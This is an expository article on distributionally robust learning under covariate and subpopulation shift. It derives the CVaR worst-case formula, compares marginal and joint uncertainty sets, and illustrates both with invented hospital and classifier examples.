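# Distributionally robust learning when only the inputs or the mix of subpopulations may shift

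## What does it mean to guard against a change in the inputs alone?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method from statistics and operations research for choosing a model, or making any other decision, when future data may differ from past data. The modeller specifies a set of distributions that the future data might follow, finds each candidate model's worst performance across that set, and chooses the model whose worst performance is best. This differs from choosing a model for its average performance on the existing data. The choice depends heavily on which distributions the set includes. Some sets allow only the inputs to change. For example, a hospital may see older patients next year, or a translation service may receive more contracts and fewer news reports, but the right diagnosis for a given patient and the right translation of a given sentence stay the same.

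### Ordinary training and what an average hides

Supervised learning starts from pairs: an input $X$ (a photograph, a sentence, a person's record) and a label $Y$ that a model should predict from it. A loss function $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ scores the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on one pair. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training pairs:

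$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

With enough data, this average comes close to the expected loss under $P$, the distribution that produced the training pairs. Minimizing it makes sense if the model will be used on data from $P$. It makes less sense if one part of $P$ matters most, or if the proportions of the parts may change, because an average weights each group by its size. If a model errs on 3% of cases in a group with 95% of the data, and on 40% of cases in the rest, its overall error is just under 5%. Halving the small group's error would lower the overall error by only one percentage point.

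Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, measured a gap of this kind on a standard letter-recognition data set. They merged the letters into two classes and trained a linear classifier by ERM. Its test error was 17.5%. Under the worst mix of the original letters within a fixed distance of the training mix, the error rose to 52.1%, no better than random guessing. A linear model is weak, and the figure would differ for a larger network, but nothing in the ERM objective penalizes the gap.

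If every training example had a group label, a modeller could check each group, but often nobody has such labels. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2023) addresses this problem, using demographic groups and collections of text as examples. The paper's first version, released in 2019 as *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, cites language identification and video analysis as tasks where privacy concerns keep developers from recording group membership.

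### The worst case over a set of distributions

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one a model meets in use. DRO handles it through an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, the collection of data distributions against which the model must do well. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

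The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The expectation is the model's average loss if the data follow $Q$. The supremum is the largest average loss that any $Q$ in the set can produce, and the minimum is over models. Researchers often describe this as a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the model and picks the distribution in the set that maximizes its loss, and the learner chooses a model in anticipation. If the set contains only $P$, the adversary has no choice and the objective is the expected loss that ERM approximates.

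If the distribution the model later encounters lies in $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's expected loss there cannot exceed the worst-case value. If it lies outside, there is no guarantee. Most constructions define the set as a ball around $P$ with some radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that a small radius may leave the target distribution outside, while a large one covers more shifts but is more conservative. If two sets both contain the shift a modeller fears, the one with fewer irrelevant distributions will give a smaller, more informative worst case. This is the reason to ask which parts of the data distribution can plausibly change.

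### Inputs, and labels given the inputs

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into two pieces,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X).$$

The first says how often each input turns up. The second says which labels go with an input, and how often, for inputs that admit more than one. Covariate shift is a change in the first piece while the second stays the same ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable). It has a convenient consequence. Define the conditional risk of a model at $x$ as its expected loss there, averaged over the labels that $x$ can have:

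$$R_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y)) \mid X=x\big].$$

Under covariate shift from $P$ to $Q$, the conditional risk $R_\theta$ does not change, and the new expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}[R_\theta(X)]$. An adversary who can change only the input distribution can therefore raise the expected loss only by shifting probability towards inputs where the conditional risk is higher.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the labels come about. Duchi and colleagues regard it as appropriate when human annotators produce the label from $X$. An annotator who judges whether two sentences mean the same thing sees the two sentences and nothing else. Whether they came from a newspaper or a restaurant review can affect how often such a pair occurs, but it cannot affect the judgement except through the words. (A change of annotators, or of their instructions, could still break the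 assumption.)

Their doubtful case is the prediction of reoffending. Let $X$ be the type of crime and $Y$ whether the person offends again, and let the groups of interest be racial groups. Income and place of residence plausibly affect reoffending, and they differ between groups, but $X$ does not include them. Suppose that, for the same offence, 20% of people with a steady income reoffend and 40% of people without one do. The reoffending rate for that offence is then 30% in a population split evenly between the two, but 36% in a group where four in five lack a steady income, so $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the populations. Recording income would repair the assumption in this invented example, so whether covariate shift holds depends on which variables are recorded as well as on the world.

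### When the target population is known

The older and larger literature on covariate shift deals with an easier situation, in which the modeller knows the population she wants to serve. A survey may have too few young respondents, but the census gives the true age distribution. The remedy is importance weighting. Write $p$ for the density of inputs in the training data and $q$ for the density in the target population. Then

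$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\right],$$

because multiplying by $q/p$ under the integral replaces one input density by the other, and the factor $P(Y\mid X)$ is common to both sides. The fraction $q(x)/p(x)$ is the density ratio: how many times more likely an input is under the shifted distribution than under the training distribution. If people under thirty make up 10% of the respondents and 20% of the population, each young respondent gets weight 2 and every other respondent gets 80/90, or about 0.89. The identity requires that the training data cover the target, since no weight can bring back inputs that never occur in training.

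Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when to weight by the density ratio. If the model class is misspecified, meaning that no single model in it gives the best possible prediction for every input, the density ratio is the best weight as the sample grows. If the class contains the correct model, it is best in the limit not to weight at all. For moderate samples the best weight is somewhere between these two, and Shimodaira selected it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

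In practice the ratio is rarely known and has to be estimated from data. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing tends to work badly when the inputs have many dimensions, so Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) estimated the ratio directly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a simple way to do this, which is to pool equal numbers of training and target inputs and fit a logistic regression that predicts which source an input came from. If the fitted log-odds of "target" at $x$ are $h(x)$, the weight is $\exp(h(x))$. Estimating the ratio remains a core difficulty according to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), which studies a remedy that combines the weights with a preliminary regression model.

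All of these methods need the target population, or at least a sample of unlabelled inputs from it. A developer who wants a model to serve next year's users, or a minority that no column of the data set identifies, has no such sample and so has no $q$ for the numerator. The worst-case approach replaces the single known $q$ with a set of candidates and uses the one on which the model does worst. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats an intermediate case, in which the modeller has unlabelled target inputs and uses them to limit where the adversary may move the inputs. The labels come from the training distribution, and a separate correction for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ is zero when $P(Y\mid X)$ does not change.

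### The joint set and the two restricted sets

The standard uncertainty set in DRO makes no distinction between inputs and labels. One common version, which Hu and colleagues analyse, contains every distribution $Q$ of input-label pairs with

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right] \le \delta,$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the density ratio for pairs and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The choice $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The adversary can put a separate weight on every pair $(x,y)$, subject to an overall budget $\delta$. Optimization over sets like this one is joint DRO.

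Marginal DRO, the term that Duchi and colleagues gave to their method, takes away the adversary's control over labels. One restricted set contains all distributions that keep $P(Y\mid X)$ and whose input distribution $Q_X$ stays within some bound of the training inputs $P_X$:

$$\big\{\,Q = Q_X\,P_{Y\mid X} \;:\; D(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)\le \rho \,\big\},$$

with $D$ a divergence and $\rho$ the bound. The other restricted set starts from groups of people or cases. A subpopulation is a component of the input distribution, and the modeller fixes a minimum size $\alpha$, the smallest share that a subpopulation may have and still be guarded against. The set is

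$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \big\{\,Q_X : P_X = a\,Q_X + (1-a)\,Q_X' \ \text{ for some } a\ge\alpha \text{ and some distribution } Q_X' \,\big\}.$$

This second set is a special case of the first. If $Q_X$ makes up a share $a \ge \alpha$ of $P_X$, then $a\,Q_X$ never exceeds $P_X$, so the density ratio is at most $1/a$, and hence at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the ratio never exceeds $1/\alpha$, then $(P_X-\alpha Q_X)/(1-\alpha)$ is never negative, so it is a distribution and can serve as $Q_X'$. Requiring a minimum size of $\alpha$ is therefore the same as capping the density ratio at $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, no input may become more than ten times as common as it was in training. With $\alpha=1$, the set contains only $P_X$, and the objective is that of ordinary training. The worst case over this set has a closed form, the average conditional risk over the $\alpha$ fraction of inputs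 where that risk is highest, which is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).

The definition requires no list of groups. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the population has some trait, recorded or not, the inputs of the people who have it form a large enough component of $P_X$ for their distribution to be in the set. This also holds for combinations of traits that no one thought to check. But membership covers only the group's inputs. The guarantee extends to the group's actual losses only if its members have the same distribution of labels given $X$ as everyone else, which was not true in the reoffending example.

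The joint counterpart of $\mathcal{P}_\alpha$ has the same form, with $P$, $Q$ and $Q'$ as distributions of pairs. It is a larger set because it lets an adversary treat people with identical records differently. If only one of two such people reoffended, the adversary can drop one and keep the other, and in general can choose the "subpopulation" of all cases that the model got wrong. An adversary who may reweight only the inputs has to take the same fraction of each. Every member of the inputs-only set corresponds to a member of the joint set with the same density ratios, so the joint worst case is at least as large.

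Even the restricted set can be wider than a modeller wants, because the shift may involve only a few variables. Computer-vision data sets, for example, draw heavily on images from western Europe and the United States, and a developer might want similar performance across locations without requiring it across every visual feature. Duchi and colleagues define subpopulations through a part of $X$, the core attributes $Z$, and treat the remaining inputs together with $Y$ as the outcome. Here $Z$ is the location. The assumption is now that the distribution of everything else given $Z$ stays fixed.

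### Fixed categories with shifting weights

The idea that only the proportions of hidden groups change is older than the work on marginal DRO. Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (2007) modelled training and test data as mixtures of the same sources in different proportions. It used "covariate shift" more loosely than most later papers, to cover three types of change. In the first, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in training and test, which is the sense used above. In the second, the class proportions change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. In the third, "latent prior probability change", the distribution of inputs and labels within each latent category stays fixed and only the proportions of the categories change. The method still needed unlabelled inputs from the test population. On 100 artificial data sets built to fit the assumption, its average squared error was 0.61,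 against 0.80 for importance weighting and 0.88 for a regression that ignored the shift.

Hu and colleagues dropped the known target and gave the category weights to an adversary. Their set contains the distributions with

$$q(x,y\mid z)=p(x,y\mid z), \qquad q(z)\neq p(z) \text{ allowed},$$

again within a divergence bound. The adversary now has one weight per category where it had one per example. The user must supply the categories, for instance class labels, finer sub-categories of a class, or the time and place of collection, on the reasoning that data gathered in the same circumstances will probably become more or less common together.

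This assumption resembles covariate shift but does not imply it. Suppose the categories are diagnoses and the share of flu among a clinic's patients doubles. Flu causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with a cough is now more likely to have it, so $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. The two assumptions agree when the input determines the category. In the letter-recognition experiment, if each image is clear enough to identify its letter, it also determines the class whatever the mix of letters, so reweighting the letters changes only how often each kind of image appears. Robustness to one kind of shift therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) observes that the robustness certificates of most existing methods do not separate uncertainty about the inputs from uncertainty about the labelling.

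## How is the worst case worked out when only the inputs may shift?

If the distribution of labels given inputs cannot change, an adversary who picks the new population needs only one piece of information about a model, its conditional risk at each input. Hold the parameters $\theta$ fixed for now, drop them from the notation, and write $\mu(x)$ for the conditional risk at $x$. The worst case over subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$ is then

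$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q_X\in\mathcal{P}_\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}[\mu(X)].$$

Finding the worst case over infinitely many distributions reduces to a search for one number, the level of risk that separates the worst $\alpha$ fraction of inputs from the rest.

### Subpopulations as weights

Because a minimum share of $\alpha$ is the same as a cap of $1/\alpha$ on the density ratio $L=dQ_X/dP_X$, the search can run over weights on the inputs. It makes no difference that some subpopulations are larger than the minimum: one that makes up 30% of the data is also a component with a share of 20%, with the surplus moved into the remainder $Q_X'$. The adversary's problem becomes a choice of weights,

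$$W_\alpha=\sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L(X)\mu(X)]\;:\;0\le L\le 1/\alpha,\ \ \mathbb{E}_P[L(X)]=1\big\},$$

with a linear objective and linear constraints.

### A threshold in place of a distribution

Let $(t)_+$ stand for $t$ if $t$ is positive and for zero otherwise. Pick any admissible weights $L$ and any number $\eta$. Because the weights average to one,

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mu]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[L(\mu-\eta)]\;\le\;\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big].$$

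The inequality holds because inputs with $\mu$ below $\eta$ contribute negative terms, so leaving them out cannot lower the total, and inputs with $\mu$ above $\eta$ have a weight of at most $1/\alpha$. The right-hand side does not contain $L$, so every choice of $\eta$ gives an upper bound on the loss of every subpopulation in the set, and the lowest bound is the most useful.

That lowest ceiling is exact. The two sides are equal if $L=1/\alpha$ wherever $\mu>\eta$ and $L=0$ wherever $\mu<\eta$, with anything in between allowed for inputs exactly at $\eta$. Such weights can average to one only if

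$$P(\mu(X)>\eta)\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;P(\mu(X)\ge\eta),$$

which is the definition of a $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of $\mu(X)$. A quantile always exists. If $\eta$ is one, the inputs above it use up a total weight of $P(\mu>\eta)/\alpha\le 1$, and the inputs at $\eta$ take the remainder without breaking the cap. Hence

$$W_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

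Rockafellar and Uryasev published this formula for CVaR in 2000, for portfolio losses. The finance literature applies it to the loss itself, but Duchi and colleagues apply it to $\mu(X)$ so that the adversary cannot change how the labels depend on the inputs.

The slope of the expression in braces explains why a quantile appears. Raising $\eta$ slightly adds to the first term and subtracts $P(\mu>\eta)/\alpha$ times as much from the second. The two effects balance when the fraction of inputs above the threshold is $\alpha$. The threshold on its own is a poor summary of the worst case, though, because it does not depend on how far the risks above it lie. The worst-case loss adds the average excess of the tail to it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, state a third equivalent form, the average of the upper quantiles:

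$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt,\qquad q_{1-t}=\text{the }(1-t)\text{-quantile of }\mu(X).$$

If no probability mass lies exactly at the threshold $\eta^*$, the worst subpopulation is the set of inputs with $\mu(x)\ge\eta^*$, each given weight $1/\alpha$, and $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu$ over that set. If there is mass at the threshold, the worst subpopulation includes only part of that mass.

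For training, minimizing over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together turns the min-max problem into a single minimization, which is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$. If the conditional risk always lies between 0 and $M$, the best $\eta$ does too, and the search can be limited to that interval. However, the data contain losses, not conditional risks, and estimating the conditional risk $\mu$ from one label per input is itself a hard problem.

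### Four types of patient

An invented example illustrates the weights and the threshold. A model serves two hospitals, A and B, and its inputs are the hospital and one of two age groups, which gives four input types. Its loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the conditional risk is the error rate for each input type.

| Input type | Share | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, hospital A | 0.50 | 0.1 |
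| Younger, hospital B | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Older, hospital A | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Older, hospital B | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The average loss is $0.05+0.06+0.075+0.045=0.23$. For a discrete variable, the weights problem is a small linear program, which Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes as

$$\max\Big\{\sum_e q_e\mu_e\;:\;\sum_e q_e=1,\ \ 0\le q_e\le p_e/\alpha\Big\},$$

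where $p_e$ is the share of type $e$ in the training data and $q_e$ its share in the shifted population. The solution is greedy: fill the riskiest type to its cap, then the next riskiest, until the shares add up to one.

Take $\alpha=0.2$. No type may become more than five times as common, so older patients at B can rise from 5% to 25%, and older patients at A can fill the remaining 75%, which is exactly their cap. The worst-case loss is $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.5=0.6$. In the dual form at $\eta=0.5$, only older patients at B exceed the threshold, by 0.4, and

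$$0.5+\frac{1}{0.2}\,(0.05\times0.4)=0.5+0.1=0.6.$$

The result is the same at $\eta=0.2$, where the expression is $0.2+5\,(0.15\times0.3+0.05\times0.7)=0.6$. The expression is flat from $\eta=0.2$ up to $0.5$ because the share of patients with a risk above $\eta$ is exactly 0.2 throughout that range. Londschien notes that, in general, the best thresholds may form an interval. Outside the interval the expression is larger, and both $\eta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.7$ give 0.75.

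With $\alpha=0.1$ the cap is ten. Older patients at B can now make up half of the population, and older patients at A make up the other half, so the loss is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$. The dual also gives $0.5+10\,(0.05\times0.4)=0.7$, now with $\eta=0.5$ as the only minimizer. Older patients at A have $\mu=0.5$, equal to the threshold, and their density ratio is about 3.3, well under the cap. Averaging $\mu$ over everyone with $\mu\ge0.5$ would give 0.6 and understate the worst case, so the simple description of the worst subpopulation needs its condition on probability mass.

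| $\alpha$ | Worst-case shares (younger A, younger B, older A, older B) | Worst-case loss | Best $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.1 or lower |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

Below 0.05 the loss stays at 0.9, since no type has a higher loss than older patients at B. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the general pattern for a finite number of subgroups, in which all the weight goes to the riskiest subgroup as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the weights return to their reference values as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

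The worst case is also an upper bound on the average loss of groups that are far from the worst. Patients at hospital B have a share of 0.35 and an average loss of 0.3, while $W_{0.35}$ is about 0.43. A remark in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives the general result that the average over any event with probability at least $\alpha$ is at most the CVaR at level $\alpha$, whether or not the distribution has lumps of probability like the ones here.

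### A softer limit on the weights

A cap limits the largest weight. An alternative is to limit an average of powers of the weights, which lets a few inputs go above $1/\alpha$ if most stay well below it. The Rényi divergence of order $q>1$ measures a shift this way:

$$D_q(Q_X\,\|\,P_X)=\frac{1}{q-1}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(X)^q\big].$$

As $q$ grows, the largest values of $L$ dominate the average, and in the limit the divergence is the logarithm of the largest value of $L$. The ball of infinite order with radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ is therefore the set of subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point this out for distributions of whole examples in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, and the same holds for distributions of inputs alone.

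For a finite order, let $p$ be the number with $1/p+1/q=1$. The condition $D_q(Q_X\|P_X)\le\Delta$ is the same as $\mathbb{E}[L^q]^{1/q}\le e^{\Delta/p}$. The derivation then runs as before, with Hölder's inequality doing the work of the cap:

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mu]\;\le\;\eta+\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mu-\eta)_+\big]\;\le\;\eta+e^{\Delta/p}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $\eta$ gives the exact worst case over the ball, as Duchi and colleagues show by combining their result with earlier work by Shapiro. The formula now uses the $L^p$ norm of the excess over $\eta$ instead of its mean, so large excesses count more heavily. The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\mu(x)-\eta)_+^{p-1}$. For $p=2$ they increase linearly with the risk above $\eta$, whereas the CVaR weights jump from 0 to $1/\alpha$. Duchi and colleagues rely on this smoothness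 when they estimate the worst case from data.

A higher order gives a less cautious result. Duchi and Namkoong, who use an equivalent family of divergences, observe that at a given radius, raising the order shrinks the ball and lowers the worst case. A low order also requires a stronger condition on the loss, because the worst case is finite only if the loss has a finite $p$-th moment, and $p$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1.

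Now keep the factor $1/\alpha$ from the CVaR formula and replace the mean by the norm. A mean of non-negative values never exceeds their $L^p$ norm, so

$$W_\alpha\;\le\;\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}\Big\}.$$

Duchi and colleagues train the model by minimizing this upper bound. If the bound is low, the model is certain to have a low loss on every subpopulation of share $\alpha$ or more.

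The bound can be loose, as the four patient types show. With $p=q=2$ and $\alpha=0.2$, it equals 0.9, the highest conditional risk in the table, while the true worst case is 0.6. The factor $1/\alpha$ corresponds to a Rényi ball with radius $p\log(1/\alpha)$, which contains every group with a share of at least $\alpha^p=0.04$, including a population made up entirely of older patients at B. A smaller ball with radius $\log(1/\alpha)$ still contains all the subpopulations of share $\alpha$, because $L\le1/\alpha$ implies $\mathbb{E}[L^q]\le\alpha^{-(q-1)}$. Its worst case is 0.635. The worst population in this smaller ball has about 8% younger patients at B, 53% older patients at A and 39% older patients at B, who are almost eight times as common as in training.

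Duchi and colleagues acknowledge the gap and report that in their experience it has limited effect in practice. They also limit it mathematically. For losses of at most $M$ and $\eta$ between 0 and $M$,

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}\le(M-\eta)^{1/q}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu-\eta)_+\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

which follows because no excess is larger than $M-\eta$. The norm can still be several times the mean when a small part of the population has a very high risk, as in the example.

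### Which variables define a subpopulation

So far the adversary could use every input variable. The calculation is the same if subpopulations depend only on core attributes $Z$, except that $\mu(z)$ is now the expected loss given $Z=z$. Li and colleagues use this general form, in which $Z$ may contain part of the input, metadata that the model isn't given, or the label.

Adding a variable to $Z$ can only raise the worst case or leave it alone, since any weights that depend on the hospital are also weights that depend on the hospital and the age group. In the patient example the increases are uneven:

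| Core attributes $Z$ | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Hospital | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Age group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hospital and age group | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hospital, age group and label | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.9 error rate among older patients at hospital B would not show up in separate checks by hospital and by age. Li and colleagues found the same effect in real data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. The squared error of a dosing model varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either variable alone.

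The last row of the table is the joint set, where $Z$ contains both $X$ and $Y$. The loss of an example is then a function of $Z$, so there is nothing left to average over. Errors make up 23% of all cases, so an adversary who may select on the label can choose a 20% "subpopulation" that consists entirely of errors.

Allowing only a short list of attributes to shift lowers the worst case, but it assumes that more stays fixed. If $Z$ is the hospital, the age mix within each hospital must stay the same, as must the labels. If hospital B started to receive older patients, the figure of 0.30 would no longer be guaranteed.

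Li and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss of four classifiers that assign satellite images to 62 land-use categories. They first set $Z$ to region and year, then to all the metadata (longitude, latitude, cloud cover, region and year). The estimate was lower with region and year alone. Adding the true category to either list raised the worst-case loss sharply, because some categories are much harder than others. Adding the category allows more than a shift in inputs, since the mix of categories can then change within each place and year. $Z$ never included the images, so even the longest list allowed fewer shifts than the joint set.

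There is an objection to ranking groups by $\mu$ at all, and Londschien raises it for the case where $Z$ is the environment that the data came from, such as a hospital, a region or a day. With squared error, the risk in environment $e$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat Y)^2\mid e\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[Y-\hat Y\mid e]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big[Y-\hat Y\mid e\big].$$

A high first part means predictions in that environment are off in one direction. A high second part may mean only that outcomes there are noisy, and putting extra weight on such an environment increases the variance of the fit without making it more robust. Londschien therefore takes the CVaR of the first part and the ordinary average of the second. His guarantee assumes a linear model of how the environments differ, which is stronger than anything assumed in the CVaR formula. But the problem he describes also affects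 $\mu(X)$, which is high both where a model predicts badly and where no model could predict well.

### Several values of $\alpha$ at once

Any single $\alpha$ is somewhat arbitrary, and the right choice depends on the smallest group a modeller means to protect. Li and colleagues generalize the measure by averaging over group sizes with a probability distribution $\lambda$ on the values of $\alpha$:

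$$\int_{(0,1]}W_\alpha\,d\lambda(\alpha).$$

In the patient example, putting half the weight on $\alpha=0.2$ and half on $\alpha=1$ gives a loss of $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.23=0.415$. This is the loss in a shifted population with shares of 0.25, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.15, where every type keeps at least half of its original share. Averaging in some of the ordinary loss therefore prevents the adversary from removing the easy cases altogether.

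A further step is to allow a whole class $\Lambda$ of such distributions and take the largest average. The resulting family turns out to match a concept from finance, the coherent risk measure. A risk measure $\rho$ assigns one number to a variable loss, and it is coherent if it has four properties:

- Convexity: the risk of a blend of two losses is at most the same blend of their risks.
- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is not larger either.
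- Translation equivariance: a constant added to the loss adds the same constant to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: ten times the loss means ten times the risk.

A worst-case expectation over any set of distributions has all four coherence properties, because each expectation has them and taking a supremum preserves them. Li and colleagues prove that every measure built from a class $\Lambda$ is coherent and law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of $\mu$'s values and not on which inputs have them. Conversely, if the probability space has no atoms, every law-invariant coherent risk measure that meets mild regularity conditions has this form for some $\Lambda$. Having no atoms means that any event of positive probability can be split into events of smaller positive probability. They credit the converse to Kusuoka (2001). A large family of robust objectives can therefore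 be built from worst-subpopulation losses.

Because it is law invariant, the measure of Li and colleagues cannot represent worst-case performance over a set of shifts that singles out particular inputs, although they describe it as able to represent any worst-case performance over distribution shifts. If the set contains only next year's forecast population, for example, the loss depends on whether the model does badly on the patients who will become more common, and no average of the $W_\alpha$ can capture that.

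Rényi balls do treat inputs alike, so they fit the pattern, and the ball of order 2 and radius $\log 5$ can be decomposed by hand. Its worst case of 0.635 is a weighted average of three losses from the patient example, with about 22% of the weight on the worst 5% of patients (0.9), 65% on the worst 20% (0.6) and 13% on the worst half (0.36). With many input types or a continuous distribution, the decomposition is harder to interpret. Duchi and Namkoong, who make the same connection for joint sets, say it is challenging to link the radius of a divergence ball precisely to a subpopulation size.

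## How much less pessimistic is this than letting inputs and labels shift together?

In the patient example, the worst fifth of the population that an adversary could find had an error rate of 0.60 when the adversary could reweight only the inputs, and 1.00 when it could also select on the label. This difference depends on how much the loss varies between cases with the same input, and in classification it can reverse the ranking of two models.

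### The gap at a single input

Write $J_\alpha$ for the worst case over the joint set with minimum size $\alpha$. The threshold formula applies as before, with the loss $\ell$ of a single example in place of the conditional risk $\mu(X)$:

$$J_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The function $t\mapsto(t-\eta)_+$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Applied to the labels that an input $x$ can have, this gives

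$$(\mu(x)-\eta)_+\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\mid X=x\big].$$

If we average over the inputs, add $\eta$ to both sides and minimize over $\eta$, we get $W_\alpha\le J_\alpha$ for every model. This also follows from the joint set being larger.

The gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality has a simple form. At a given threshold it equals

$$\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\mid X=x\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-\ell)_+\mid X=x\big]\Big\}.$$

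If every label that $x$ can have leads to a loss on the same side of $\eta$, one of the two terms is zero and so is the gap. The gap is positive at inputs where some labels put the loss above $\eta$ and others put it below. The joint adversary benefits from treating cases with the same input differently only at these inputs.

For non-negative losses, the joint worst case $J_\alpha$ is at most $1/\alpha$ times the marginal worst case $W_\alpha$, because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, so $J_\alpha$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\ell]/\alpha$, while $W_\alpha$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$. Random labelling errors can reach this limit. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong, with the same chance at every input, and that a classifier always predicts the right category. Its conditional risk is 0.1 everywhere, so $W_\alpha=0.1$ for every $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the joint worst case puts all its weight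 on the mislabelled cases, so $J_\alpha=1$, the worst possible score, even though no classifier can predict better.

### Labels that the input determines

If the label is a function of the input, so is the loss, and $\mu(X)=\ell$. The two worst cases are then equal for every model and every $\alpha$, because an adversary who wants the misclassified images can select them without using the labels. Restricting the shift to inputs therefore makes the population objective no less pessimistic, although it may still affect an estimate from a finite sample.

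The joint and marginal values can be equal even with noisy labels, so Duchi and colleagues' statement that the joint value is larger unless $Y$ is a deterministic function of $X$ is slightly too strong. One such case follows from a lemma in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which shows that if a non-negative quantity is above zero for at most a share $\alpha$ of the population, its CVaR is its average divided by $\alpha$. For example, suppose a classifier errs on 40% of cases in one tenth of the inputs and never errs elsewhere. With $\alpha=0.2$, the lemma applies to both the individual errors and the conditional risk, so both worst cases are $0.04/0.2=0.2$. The best threshold is zero and no loss lies below it, so the joint adversary has nothing to drop.

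### Two classifiers in opposite order

Suppose that the core attribute $Z$ is membership of one of two groups, with shares of 80% and 20%, so that the marginal adversary may change only the mix of the groups. Two invented classifiers have these error rates:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the 80% group | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Error in the 20% group | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average error | 0.140 | 0.144 |
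| Joint worst case, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Marginal worst case, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The joint values are the average errors divided by 0.2, since errors make up less than a fifth of all cases and the adversary can include all of them. The marginal values are the error rates in the smaller group, which has exactly the minimum size. Classifier A is better by the joint criterion, but B is better by the marginal one.

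The joint ranking is a poor guide to how the smaller group fares. Of A's errors, 8 percentage points come from the larger group and 6 from the smaller one, so at least 40% of the joint adversary's subpopulation consists of people from the larger group who happened to get a wrong prediction. B makes more errors in the larger group, and the joint ranking counts them as heavily as errors in the smaller group.

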